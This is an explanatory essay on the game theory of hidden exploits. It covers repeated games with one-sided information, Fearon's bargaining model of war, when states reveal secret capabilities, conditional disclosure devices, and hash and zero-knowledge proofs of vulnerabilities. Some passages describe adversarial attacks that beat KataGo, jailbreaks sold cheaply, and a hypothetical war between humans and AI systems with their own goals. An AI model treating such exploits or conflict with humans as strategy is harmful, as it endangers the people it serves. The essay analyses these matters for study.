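The defender can limit the holder to cav *u*(*p*) without knowing the holder's strategy or ever learning the secret. The defender keeps a running average of what they would have lost in each possible state and chooses moves that push every average down towards a target, which is 1/4 for each state in the example. If the holder keeps attacking A, the average loss for the state where the exploit fits A tends to rise above 1/4, and the defender responds by guarding A more often. The method comes from a theorem by David Blackwell about games whose payoffs are lists of numbers.

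### When a partial signal is best

In a second example, the holder chooses a row and the defender chooses one of three columns. The two states are again equally likely.

| | State A: left | State A: middle | State A: right | State B: left | State B: middle | State B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the holder ignores the secret, the defender plays right every time. The gains and losses of 2 cancel out, so the holder averages 0. If the holder reveals the secret, the defender plays middle in state A and left in state B, and the holder again gets 0.

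Now suppose the holder picks a row at random at the start and keeps to it, choosing top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B. A defender who sees top raises their belief in state A from 1/2 to 3/4. Their average losses against top are then 3, 1 and 1 for the three columns, so they lose at least 1 per round. If they see bottom, their belief falls to 1/4, and by symmetry they again lose at least 1 per round.

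This result follows from the shape of *u*, which has peaks of height 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 and falls to 0 between them, so the stretched string passes over the dip at height 1. At even odds, the defender can hedge with the right-hand column and lose nothing on average. After the signal, that hedge loses on average, but the defender is still too unsure to rely on either of the other columns. The strategy doesn't depend on deception, so it works even if the defender knows the holder's lottery in advance.

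In other games the holder should use the secret openly. Renault gives an example in which the holder either loses 1 or breaks even, and the secret identifies the row that never loses. The defender learns the state from the holder's first move but cannot use this information.

| Game, at even odds | Ignore the secret | Use it openly | Best long-run plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems | 1/4 | 0 | Ignore it: 1/4 |
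| Three columns | 0 | 0 | Reveal part of it: 1 |
| Avoiding a loss | −1/4 | 0 | Use it openly: 0 |

In all three games the holder needs to signal at most once, at the start. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) proved in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that a single signal is also enough to secure the most the holder can guarantee under many other long-run goals, such as keeping the frequency of successes above some level. Their result does not cover goals that give early rounds more weight.

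### Spreading, mixing and disguising attacks

Every visible move by the holder of an exploit is evidence that they have it. The evidence is stronger when someone with the exploit is much more likely to make that move than someone without it. Using an exploit rarely is therefore poor protection if nobody else would make that attack, because the first use reveals it. The holder also has to make similar attacks that don't rely on the exploit, so that the real ones don't stand out. In the example with two systems, this wastes half of the attacks on a system where they cannot work.

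Sorin explains that when players see each other's moves only imperfectly, a player may be able to use a secret without revealing it. For example, if the defender could not tell which system the holder had attacked, the holder could attack the right one every round and earn 1/2, twice as much as before. The theorem still holds if *u*(*p*) is redefined as the best the holder can do with strategies that look the same to the defender in every state.

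People find it hard to ignore what they know. Jacquemet and Koessler had 33 pairs of people play a version of the first example in a Strasbourg laboratory. Before the last round, the informed players should have chosen the revealing move about half the time. In two-round games they chose it 89% of the time in the first round. They were more careful in five-round games, starting at 58% and reaching 85% by the fourth round. In the units used above, they averaged 0.265 per round in the five-round games, against 0.307 for perfect play. Knowing the secret still helped them, as players in a control group who didn't know it averaged 0.21.

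### Computing the best strategy

Aumann and Maschler's theorem identifies the value of the game but does not give a method for calculating it. Finding the best split of the defender's belief is hard because each possible belief leads to a different game to solve first. Gilpin and Sandholm published the first algorithm for this. It places a grid of points over the possible beliefs and calculates *u* at each point by linear programming, a standard and fast technique. A final linear program then finds the mixture of grid points that averages to the starting belief and has the highest average *u*.

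The result is approximate, but a finer grid makes it as accurate as the user likes. This kind of method may be unable to give an exact answer, since in some games the best probabilities are irrational. The algorithm also outputs the holder's strategy, which is an opening lottery followed by play that ignores the secret. The defender solves at most one small linear program per round to apply Blackwell's method.

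The algorithm is practical only when the list of possible secrets is short. A grid in steps of one percentage point has 101 points for two possible secrets and more than four trillion for ten. If an attacker might hold any of hundreds of exploits, the grid is far too large to use unless someone first groups the exploits into a few types.

Later work has extended such calculations to players who move continuously, as vehicles do. Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2025), in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information*, studied a contest in which each player tries to be closer to a target that only one of them knows. In such games, a single opening signal may not be enough, and the informed player may need to delay revealing information or shift the opponent's belief at several points. Their *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) describes a faster method for a simpler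 class of these games. The method recalculates the informed player's strategy about ten times a second, fast enough to adjust to random disturbances during play.

### Where the model fits exploits badly

This model assumes that the defender knows every possible secret and the odds of each, which real defenders seldom do. David Wu could hardly have put odds on the ring trick before anyone had found it. Under the standard rule for updating beliefs, a possibility that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the evidence, so a defender who had left the real exploit off the list would never come to suspect it. A real defender would eventually add it, but the model doesn't allow for that. The model also assumes that the holder knows the defender's odds. Renault cites an example in which the holder is unsure of them and the game has no single long-run value.

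Defenders of real systems also often see whether an attack worked. A successful break-in can reveal far more than the choice of target, so hiding the secret is probably harder in practice than in the model.

The state is also fixed for the whole game, so the secret never expires. Renault describes a version in which the state can change at random. Suppose that after each round the exploit still fits the same system with probability *a* and otherwise switches to the other one. For *a* between 1/2 and 2/3, the long-run value is *a*/(4*a* − 1). This is 0.4 when *a* is 2/3 and 0.5 when *a* is 1/2, compared with 0.25 for a secret that never changes. The holder can use the secret more freely because old moves soon stop being useful evidence, much as low persistence favours early use of a single exploit.

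A patch is different because the defender chooses to make it, often in response to an attack. In the first example, the defender can guard the right system forever, which works much like a patch, but cannot fix the weakness and then guard something else. The closest extension lets the uninformed player control how the state changes, but Renault reports a counterexample showing that such a game may have no long-run value. The theorem therefore cannot simply be applied to exploits that a defender can repair.

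Finally, in this model one side's gain is always the other's loss. Knowing a secret therefore can never hurt the holder, who can always ignore it, and the two sides have nothing to negotiate about. That assumption may fit a Go match, but it doesn't fit a dispute that both sides would gain from settling.

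## Why a hidden exploit can make bargaining fail

A hidden exploit can keep two rivals from reaching a settlement they would both prefer to a fight, because it gives them different expectations of how the fight would go.

### Why rational rivals can usually settle

Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why governments that weigh costs and benefits ever go to war. He compares them to two players who can share $100 if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each player, so any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69 leaves both better off.

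If one side would win a fight with probability *p*, and the two sides would lose *a* and *b* by fighting, both would rather accept any division that gives the first side between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* than fight. This range exists however unequal the sides are, because a weaker side gets less. This is true if neither side likes gambling with the stakes and they can divide the prize or make up the difference with payments. Fearon thinks both conditions are usually met. For example, princes used to buy and sell land, and mafia families have shared out building contracts by lottery.

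The two sides can still fail to agree on a split within the range if they disagree about the odds. If both players in the example were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. But rational people with the same information should estimate the same odds, so if the two sides disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Since they could share what they know and settle, Fearon looks for the cause of war in whatever stops them from sharing it.

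### An example with one offer

As an illustration, suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and a fight would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. B may hold an exploit against A's systems. B wins a fight with probability 0.7 if it has a working exploit and 0.2 if it doesn't. B knows whether it has one, while A thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

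Fighting is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to a B with an exploit and 0.1 to a B without one. A therefore has two sensible offers: 0.6, which every B accepts, and 0.1, which only a B without an exploit accepts. An offer in between gives away more than 0.1 does but prevents no additional fights.

| A's offer | B has no exploit (70%) | B has an exploit (30%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | B accepts, A keeps 0.4 | 0.40 |
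| 0.1 | B accepts, A keeps 0.9 | B fights, A gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.69 |

A offers 0.1, and they fight 30% of the time. Neither side has made a mistake, yet each fight wastes 0.2. If A had known about the exploit, it could have offered B 0.7, leaving each 0.1 better off than fighting.

Let *q* be the probability A assigns to the exploit existing. The low offer earns A an expected 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 0.9 − 0.7*q*, and the high offer earns 0.4. The two are equal when *q* is 5/7, so A should make the high offer only if it is more than about 71% sure the exploit exists.

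More generally, if an exploit adds *d* to B's chance of winning and the two sides lose a total of *F* by fighting, the cutoff is *d*/(*d* + *F*). Doubling *F* lowers the cutoff from 5/7 to 5/9. With the original *F*, a weak exploit that adds only 0.05 has a cutoff of 1/5, so A's 30% suspicion would be enough to prevent a fight. Powerful exploits are more dangerous because A must concede more to satisfy their holder, and the concession is needless if the exploit doesn't exist.

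The example depends on A making only one offer. When B refuses 0.1, A learns that the exploit is real and would now rather give 0.6 than fight. But if A were known to raise its offer after a refusal, a B without an exploit would refuse too. Real negotiators can usually make another offer, so the example probably overstates how often talks end in a fight.

In Fearon's version, A is unsure how much B minds the costs of fighting. Fearon shows that A's best demand carries some risk of war under a wide range of conditions, as long as A's costs are not too high. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly decides whether a particular war breaks out. Chance also plays a part in the example, since A makes the same offer every time and the outcome depends on what B happens to hold.

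### Why B doesn't simply speak up

Suppose B can make a statement before A's offer. If A gave 0.6 to every B that claimed to have an exploit, a B without one would make the same claim and gain 0.5. A would learn nothing from the claim and would go back to offering 0.1.

Fearon proves a general version of this by contradiction. Suppose A made a mild demand after one statement by B and a harsh demand after another. Any B that would give in to the harsh demand would make the first statement. Only a B that would fight rather than accept the harsh demand would still make the second, so that demand would be certain to start a war, and A would do better to drop it. Talk that has no direct effect on either side's payoffs therefore leaves A's demand and the risk of war unchanged, at least when A does not choose its demand at random.

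German leaders reasoned in much this way in July 1914. On 18 July Jagow, the German secretary of state, wrote that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect.

A rival is more likely to believe a signal that a bluffer would be unwilling to send. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public threats that a leader would be punished at home for abandoning. Such signals can show that a government is willing to fight, but they are less useful for proving that it has an exploit, because the best evidence is often the exploit itself. If B reveals the exploit, A patches the flaw, B's chance of winning falls to 0.2, and A offers 0.1. B would have done better to keep the exploit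 secret and fight, which was worth 0.6 to B.

In this example, B has little reason to show the exploit even if A cannot patch it. A would offer exactly 0.6, which is what fighting was worth to B. All the savings from peace would go to A, whose average would rise from 0.69 to 0.75. B would need some share of those savings to have a reason to risk showing the exploit.

Fearon's closest historical case is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own untested army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about that army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to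 win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

Fearon admitted that nobody had yet worked out the theory of concealed capabilities. Slantchev later worked out part of it in *Feigning Weakness* (2010). In his model, a side that may be strong or weak makes a demand. A rival that rejects the demand can prepare further before the fight, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. A strong side sometimes makes the same modest demand a weak side would. It gets a worse deal if the rival agrees, but faces a less prepared enemy if the rival refuses.

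Slantchev uses this to explain China's behaviour in Korea in 1950. China wanted to stop American forces from unifying the country, yet it hid the troop movements that would have made its warnings believable. In late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea. China had moved in more than 300,000 troops, who marched in secret partly because American aircraft could have destroyed them on the way. China gave up some chance of deterring the Americans in return for a better chance in battle.

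The same reasoning can keep B from hinting at an exploit. Suppose A can give up 0.1 before a fight to run a security check that cuts an exploit holder's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. The check is worthwhile only if A thinks the exploit is at least 50% likely. At 30%, A would skip it. If B did something that raised A's suspicion to 60%, A would run the check, and fighting would be worth only 0.4 to B. A therefore can't treat B's silence as proof that B has no exploit.

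Fearon doubted that hidden capabilities had caused many wars. If they had, leaders should often have taken a rival's stubbornness as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this, although leaders often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that disagreements about strength might come more from the difficulty of judging a complicated situation than from secrets. This is a serious objection to the theory as an account of past wars, but it probably counts for less with exploits, because a state can't count the unknown flaws in its own systems the way it can count a rival's ships and divisions.

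### When states reveal secret capabilities

States sometimes reveal capabilities they could have hidden. Green and Long argue that earlier writers underrated the reasons for doing so in a long peacetime rivalry. A hidden capability brings no benefit during peace, whereas a revealed one may win concessions or impress allies. States are more willing to reveal a capability when it is not unique and the rival is unlikely to counter it.

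The example with A and B helps explain why both conditions matter. Suppose that once the facts are known, the two sides share the savings from peace equally, so that B receives a share equal to its chance of winning. Let *k* be the probability that B still has a working exploit after showing one, either because A failed to repair the flaw or because B has another exploit. B can expect 0.2 + 0.5*k* from showing the exploit, compared with 0.6 from hiding it and fighting. B therefore does better by showing it only if *k* is above 0.8. *k* is higher when A is slow to repair the flaw or when B can replace the exploit.

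The American programme CANOPY WING failed both tests. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear weapons. Green and Long explain that the Soviets could apparently have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. The Soviets may have fixed the vulnerabilities in their nuclear communications in the mid-1980s anyway.

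The main case in Green and Long's article is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. Holmes (2020) explains in *Article Review 145* that early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to American shores, but that they withdrew to protected waters near home as ranges grew and Western tracking improved. Each change gave both governments a reason to reconsider what to hide. Green and Long report that the case confirms their predictions, but a single rivalry can't show how well the two conditions work elsewhere.

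Holmes objects that a state can reveal part of a capability. For example, it might show that its missile can hit a ship from a certain distance but hide how the missile finds its target. This approach suits missiles, but it is harder to use with an exploit that is only a series of moves or a piece of text. Anyone who watches the exploit work may be able to copy it, unless the holder can prove the result without showing the method. Holmes also points out that secrecy has a military drawback, because a weapon that nobody can practise with under realistic conditions may perform worse than expected. The holder of an untested exploit may likewise overestimate its own chance of winning.

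Revealing a capability can also teach the rival to use it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between two critics and Green and Long, discusses the risks of technological diffusion. *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (Lewis, 1989), a paper for the US Air Force, gives an older example. Early in the Second World War the British developed chaff, which confuses radar, but at first they did not dare to use it because they feared that the Germans would copy it and bomb England unopposed. Such copying endangers only a side that shares the weakness.

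Writers disagree about whether a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three reasons a state might do so, which are to avoid direct military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Lewis thought it would seldom be worthwhile. Technical news impresses specialists, but its importance may be lost by the time it reaches political leaders. Those leaders usually have political reasons for the crisis, and a new weapon does not remove those reasons. Even if they back down, they can later develop a countermeasure. This last problem is especially serious for exploits, because a patch may take days, while a new weapon takes years.

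### Whether one exploit proves that there are more

The main objection to this argument is that B may have more than one exploit. B could show one, let A patch it, and point out that whoever found it can find others. A would then have a reason to make a better offer even though the exploit it saw no longer works.

Lewis made a similar argument about peacetime rivalry. After a few surprises, Soviet planners might worry about other American capabilities they had not detected, and Soviet leaders might stop trusting their staff's estimates. The leaders would then be less likely to see an attack as the least risky choice.

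*Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) finds in a bargaining model that a strong state can prove its strength by deliberately making itself less effective in combat, provided that stronger states cope better with the handicap. Giving up an exploit meets this condition, because the loss is small for a B with five more and severe for a B with none. Suppose a B with only one exploit reveals it to suggest that it has others. If A believes the bluff, it offers 0.6, which is no more than fighting was worth to B before the reveal, so B gains nothing. If A doesn't believe it, it offers 0.1, and B loses 0.5.

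This works only if the exploit would have mattered in the fight. If B had no serious exploit, it could buy a minor one and reveal it, hoping to raise A's offer from 0.1 to 0.6. A jailbreak that anyone can buy for $300 is therefore poor evidence that its owner has anything better.

B may also honestly overestimate its ability to find more exploits. Suppose half of those who show a valuable exploit have a reliable method and the other half were lucky. A then puts the chance of another live exploit at about 50%, which is still below 5/7, and offers 0.1. But if only one in ten of the lucky ones could produce a second exploit, a second demonstration would raise the chance that B has a reliable method from 50% to 91%. B could then get the higher offer, but would have given up two exploits.

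The Go experiments are good evidence that a supply of AI exploits can exist, since finding a new attack on each repaired KataGo took only a fraction of the compute used to train the program. After 500 GPU-days of training, Tseng and colleagues' atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original ring adversary learned to beat the unpatched program. If the work could be divided evenly among 100 chips, it would take five days, whereas retraining KataGo took months.

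But the researchers could practise on the repaired program, and an attacker who has revealed an exploit may not be able to. A government can patch a weapon system and keep the new version secret, so the attacker would have to practise on an old copy and hope that the new exploit also works on the patched version.

Most of the reliable attacks were also versions of the ring trick, so a defence that fixed that weakness would stop most of the known attacks at once. Before making a better offer, A should ask how many separate faults B can exploit. If ten exploits share one fault, one good patch may stop them all, and B may help A find that patch by showing one of them.

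A demonstration may also be unnecessary. If A already knows that anyone with moderate resources can find a new exploit, its estimate may be above 5/7 from the start, and it will make the high offer without seeing one. Showing an exploit helps most when A doubts that B can find others but B can in fact find them quickly enough to matter in the dispute. Finding others that quickly seems plausible for an AI program that anyone can download and test, but less plausible for a private system. A lucky discovery in ordinary software is weak evidence that B can keep finding exploits.

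### When showing strength leads to a race or a first strike

Even if A is convinced that B can keep finding exploits, A may decide to fight before B finds any more instead of settling. Fearon attributes such preventive wars to the lack of any way to enforce promises. B would like to promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but nothing would hold B to that promise. A therefore expects a worse deal every year after B gets stronger, and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

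In Fearon's model the two sides share a new prize in every period, and the winner of a war takes all the later prizes. The rising side wins with probability *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on. The discount rate is *w*, as in the timing formula, and war costs the declining side *c*. It attacks if

*wp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *w*)².

Suppose B's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.7 as it builds up a stock of exploits, and that *w* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.1. The left side is then 0.43 and the right side is 0.001, so A attacks now, and would do so even if war cost it ten times as much. A and B agree about the odds throughout, so sharing more information would not prevent the attack. A attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if B never intends to attack.

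B can also be pushed into attacking first by the threat of a patch, for the same reason. Suppose A has learned of the exploit and is about to patch the flaw, which will raise A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8. B is now the declining side, and the left side of the formula is 0.42. To avoid the fight, A could promise to leave the flaw open or to keep giving B a large share after the patch, but B has no reason to believe either promise.

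Fearon also looks at cases where each side does better by attacking first. No settlement can hold by itself if striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. In the example, B needs at least 0.6 to refrain from attacking while the exploit works. If A can patch the flaw and attack before B moves, A needs at least 0.7. Together they need 1.3, but the prize is worth only 1. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often cause wars, since the great powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages more often narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes other problems harder to solve.

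Lewis imagines that Britain secretly has a few atomic bombs as it faces Hitler before the Second World War. Hints about secret weapons don't convince him. Showing German scientists how to solve a design problem might give them what they lack to build their own bomb. A test explosion in a remote place might fail, or suggest that Britain was afraid to fight. British planners then consider bombing a real target, and preventive war begins to look like the least unreasonable choice. The story shows how the search for a convincing demonstration can bring about the war it was meant to prevent, though not how likely this is.

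Fear of a pre-emptive attack can be a reason for secrecy. Lewis writes that Germany hid its discovery of nerve agents in the late 1930s partly because its enemies might have taken an announcement as a threat and used chemical weapons first.

An arms race is less dangerous than a war, and it may even benefit the side that revealed the capability. When the United States openly developed a high-flying bomber, the B-70, the Soviet Union responded with an expensive fighter and missile. The Americans later chose low-flying bombers, which neither weapon was well designed to stop. The owner of an AI system might likewise spend heavily on defences against the revealed exploit and neglect others. But it might also discover how to block that whole class of exploits, or train its own attacker.

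Some writers apply Fearon's argument to advanced AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and especially the lack of enforceable promises create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers a conflict between humans and AI systems with their own goals. The abilities of these systems would be hard to measure and might increase suddenly. He recommends better measurement to reduce disagreements about strength, and a limit on how much AI capabilities increase so that neither side has to fear a large shift in power.

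The first remedy can lead to an attack if the second isn't also in place. Evidence that raises A's estimate of the chance that B has an exploit from 30% to 80% makes A offer 0.6 when B's strength is stable. The same evidence may make A attack if it also shows that B will soon be much stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid such an attack by giving up some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. B could similarly hand A some of its exploits to patch, as long as A could tell that B wasn't keeping the best ones.

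## Whether an exploit can be proved without being given away

In the bargaining example, A would make a better offer if it knew that B was likely to win a fight, and it doesn't need to know how B would win. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), who write about conflict between advanced AI systems, describe the aim as conveying one's chance of winning without revealing the secret behind it. B could try to prove that its exploit works while keeping it hidden, or it could show A the exploit after A has made a binding commitment not to take advantage of what it sees.

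### Why people reveal secrets they could keep

People who can prove what they know often end up revealing it even though nobody forces them to, which economists call unravelling. Suppose several people are selling used cars, and each has a mechanic's report. The owner of the best car shows the report to get a better price. Buyers then assume that the other cars are worse, so the owner of the second-best car shows their report too. This continues until only one report hasn't been shown, and buyers can infer that it belongs to the worst car.

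An exploit may not be worth much once A has seen it, whereas a car is worth just as much after the buyer has read the report, so A can learn little from B's silence. If B could prove its exploit as safely as a seller can show that report, A could treat silence as a sign that B had none, and the two would settle.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) mentions other obstacles to unravelling. Proof may be costly, or A may not know whether B can prove anything. An earlier workshop version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), gives an example with neither problem. Two firms bid for the same item, the higher bid wins, and both firms pay what they bid. Each firm could prove how much the item is worth to it, but there is an equilibrium in which neither does.

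### An inspection that shows too much

The main example in both versions concerns two countries, again called A and B, on the verge of war over territory. A proposes a division of the territory, and B either accepts it or fights. B's army may be strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. A can make a surprise attack on either place, whether or not there is a war, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, so it doesn't attack at even odds. B could let A's inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn where the weak point is.

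DiGiovanni and Clifton show that a strong B ends up fighting if the probability A assigns to B being strong is below the same cutoff as in the bargaining example. In that example, the probability is below the cutoff. Suppose a surprise attack on B's weak point would raise A's payoff by 0.15 and lower B's by 0.15, while an attack on the wrong place would lower A's payoff by 0.2. If a strong B admits the inspectors, A offers 0.6 and then attacks the weak point, which leaves B with 0.45. B expects 0.6 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

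If the inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point, DiGiovanni and Clifton expect a strong B to invite them in. Strictly speaking, B would also need at least a small share of the savings from peace, as in the bargaining example.

### Disclosing only to a matching device

When B can't disclose its strength without revealing its weak point, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure. Each side submits a device, a set of binding instructions that reads the other side's device and then determines what its own side discloses and does. Under B's device, B discloses everything and accepts an agreed division if A has submitted the agreed device. Otherwise, B discloses nothing and fights. Under A's device, A offers the agreed division and doesn't exploit the weak point if B has submitted the agreed device. Neither side has to go first, because each device checks the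 other side's device instead of waiting for the other side to act.

Suppose the agreed division gives a strong B 0.7 and a weak B 0.1. A strong B gains 0.1 compared with fighting, and a weak B loses nothing. A averages 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, compared with 0.69 if it makes its usual low offer. A weak B would like to pass for a strong one, but the inspectors would notice.

The theorem covers any number of players. It applies to every outcome that meets two conditions. The outcome has to be feasible, so that some joint plan, possibly including random choices, produces it. It also has to give each player at least as much as they could secure while everyone else tried to hold them down. For player *j* with private information *t*ⱼ, this second condition is

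*x*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) ≥ the maximum over *a*ⱼ of E[*u*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ⱼ, τ)].

Here *x*ⱼ is *j*'s average payoff from the outcome, *a*ⱼ is any action *j* might take, *u*ⱼ is *j*'s payoff, and *t* is everyone's private information. E is the average over what *j* doesn't know. The others' punishment plan, τ, can depend on their own private information but not on *j*'s.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional devices can sustain every such outcome in equilibrium, and no others. The main step is to show that no player gains by being the only one to switch. A player who submits the agreed device gets *x*ⱼ, while one who submits anything else faces τ and so gets at most *x*ⱼ.

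The theorem shows which agreements can hold but not which one to choose. The workshop paper suggests giving B a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 0.7 or 0.2. A would then average 0.65, less than the 0.69 it gets with no agreement. The agreement can still hold, because B's device commits B to rejecting any other offer, and A averages only 0.55 if B always fights. A weak B would normally take 0.1 to avoid a war, so its threat is believable only because the device binds it. Two sides with perfect devices could still fail to settle if each insisted on a different agreement.

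B's threat also depends on keeping its weak point secret from an A that submits the wrong device. If B's device disclosed the weak point anyway, A could attack it during the war and average 0.55 + 0.15 = 0.70. That is more than the agreement's 0.65, so the threat would no longer deter A. Earlier devices, by Peters and Szentes, disclosed unconditionally, so they can sustain fewer outcomes. With more than two players, the punishers share what they know with one another to coordinate, but tell the deviator nothing.

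### What the theorem assumes

A device that recognises only an exact match would reject a partner whose program differed by one harmless line. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that runs the other side's program to see whether it would disclose and keep to the agreement. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so at each step they have a small chance, ε, of cooperating without checking. A shared random signal makes them do so together. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most *u*[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1], where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

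Even with this program, the result rests on strong assumptions:

- Players can prove their private information and can't fake it.
- Players can bind themselves in advance, and the others can read what they have bound themselves to do.
- Everyone starts with the same odds for each player's possible private information.
- Everyone trusts the same source of random numbers.
- The players have settled on one agreement, and nobody deviates from it jointly with someone else.

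DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present human institution or AI system meets the requirements for transparency and commitment, and they offer the framework as an ideal standard. An AI agent that shares its source code to prove its commitments may also expose secrets held in that code. Its designers could keep the commitments and the secrets in separate modules, but a neural network may not divide so cleanly.

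A has to promise to leave the weak point alone, but it can safely patch the flaw behind an exploit, as long as it is still bound to give B the agreed share. B then loses the exploit for later disputes, so it should ask for more if the exploit would otherwise have kept working.

B wouldn't need any of this if it could prove its strength alone. Several practical methods try to do that, with varying success.

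### Publishing a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. If the function is good, nobody can work back from the string to the file or find two files that give the same string. B can therefore write its exploit in a file, publish the file's hash now and release the file later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that B had the file when it published the hash.

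In April 2026, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found in widely used software had no patch yet, so the company could not describe them publicly. Instead, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes of documents covering several of the findings, including browser exploits and a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They also note that a hash proves nothing about what is in a file, which "could be empty".

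The few hashes have since grown into a public ledger, which listed 7,349 on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. Until Anthropic has notified a project, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Otherwise, a dishonest holder could publish hashes of a thousand guesses and keep only the ones that turned out right. The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day a hash first appeared in the ledger. A sceptic should therefore count only from the day an outsider saw the hash.

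The hashes also prove little unless Anthropic eventually releases the files. When 168 findings were nearing their 90-day deadline, the security company VulnCheck wrote that the next month would be the real test. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings while the ledger showed only 202. It expected other people to find and fix more of the hashed flaws while the files remained unreleased.

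A hash can't help B win a better offer now, since a bluffer can hash an empty file, but it can help B build a reputation. Once someone else has found and patched the flaw, the exploit has little value left to lose, so B can release the file and prove that it knew of the flaw for a year while A did not. If B does this repeatedly, A has good reason to believe its next claim. If the secret is short, such as a one-line jailbreak, a rival can hash millions of guesses and compare them with the published string, so anyone committing to one should add random characters to the file before hashing it.

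### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that produces such proofs for software flaws. Both sides know the program, but only the prover knows the input that triggers the flaw. The tool translates the program into simple instructions, then builds a very large mathematical circuit that checks every step of a run and records whether the flaw occurred. The prover enters the values from its own run, and a cryptographic protocol lets the verifier confirm the result without seeing them.

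Cuéllar and colleagues tested the tool on three old flaws:

| Program | Flaw | Steps in the run | Time for the proof | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | Writes outside its memory | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | Writes outside its memory | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | Heartbleed, which leaks other users' data | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

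The verifier learns the general type of flaw and an upper limit on the number of steps. In the Heartbleed proof, it also learned a limit on the length of the malicious request and something about the kinds of instruction involved. It got no direct hint about which feature of OpenSSL was at fault. The program had 340,000 instructions, so a defender would still have had a lot to search.

Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2022) made similar proofs for compiled programs without the source code. RISC Zero's *Revolutionizing DeFi Security* describes a tool for smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain. With it, a researcher can prove that they know a damaging transaction without revealing it.

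In March 2026 Google used the method to disclose that it had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. It kept the design, a sequence of quantum operations called a circuit, secret. But it wanted to support its estimates because, as Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* points out, unfounded claims about such attacks can themselves undermine confidence in a currency. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first use of a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a novel vulnerability, though Succinct made the software Google used and has an interest in the claim.

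The proof showed that a hidden circuit, run in Google's simulator, performed one essential step of the attack correctly on 9,024 random inputs and stayed within stated size limits.

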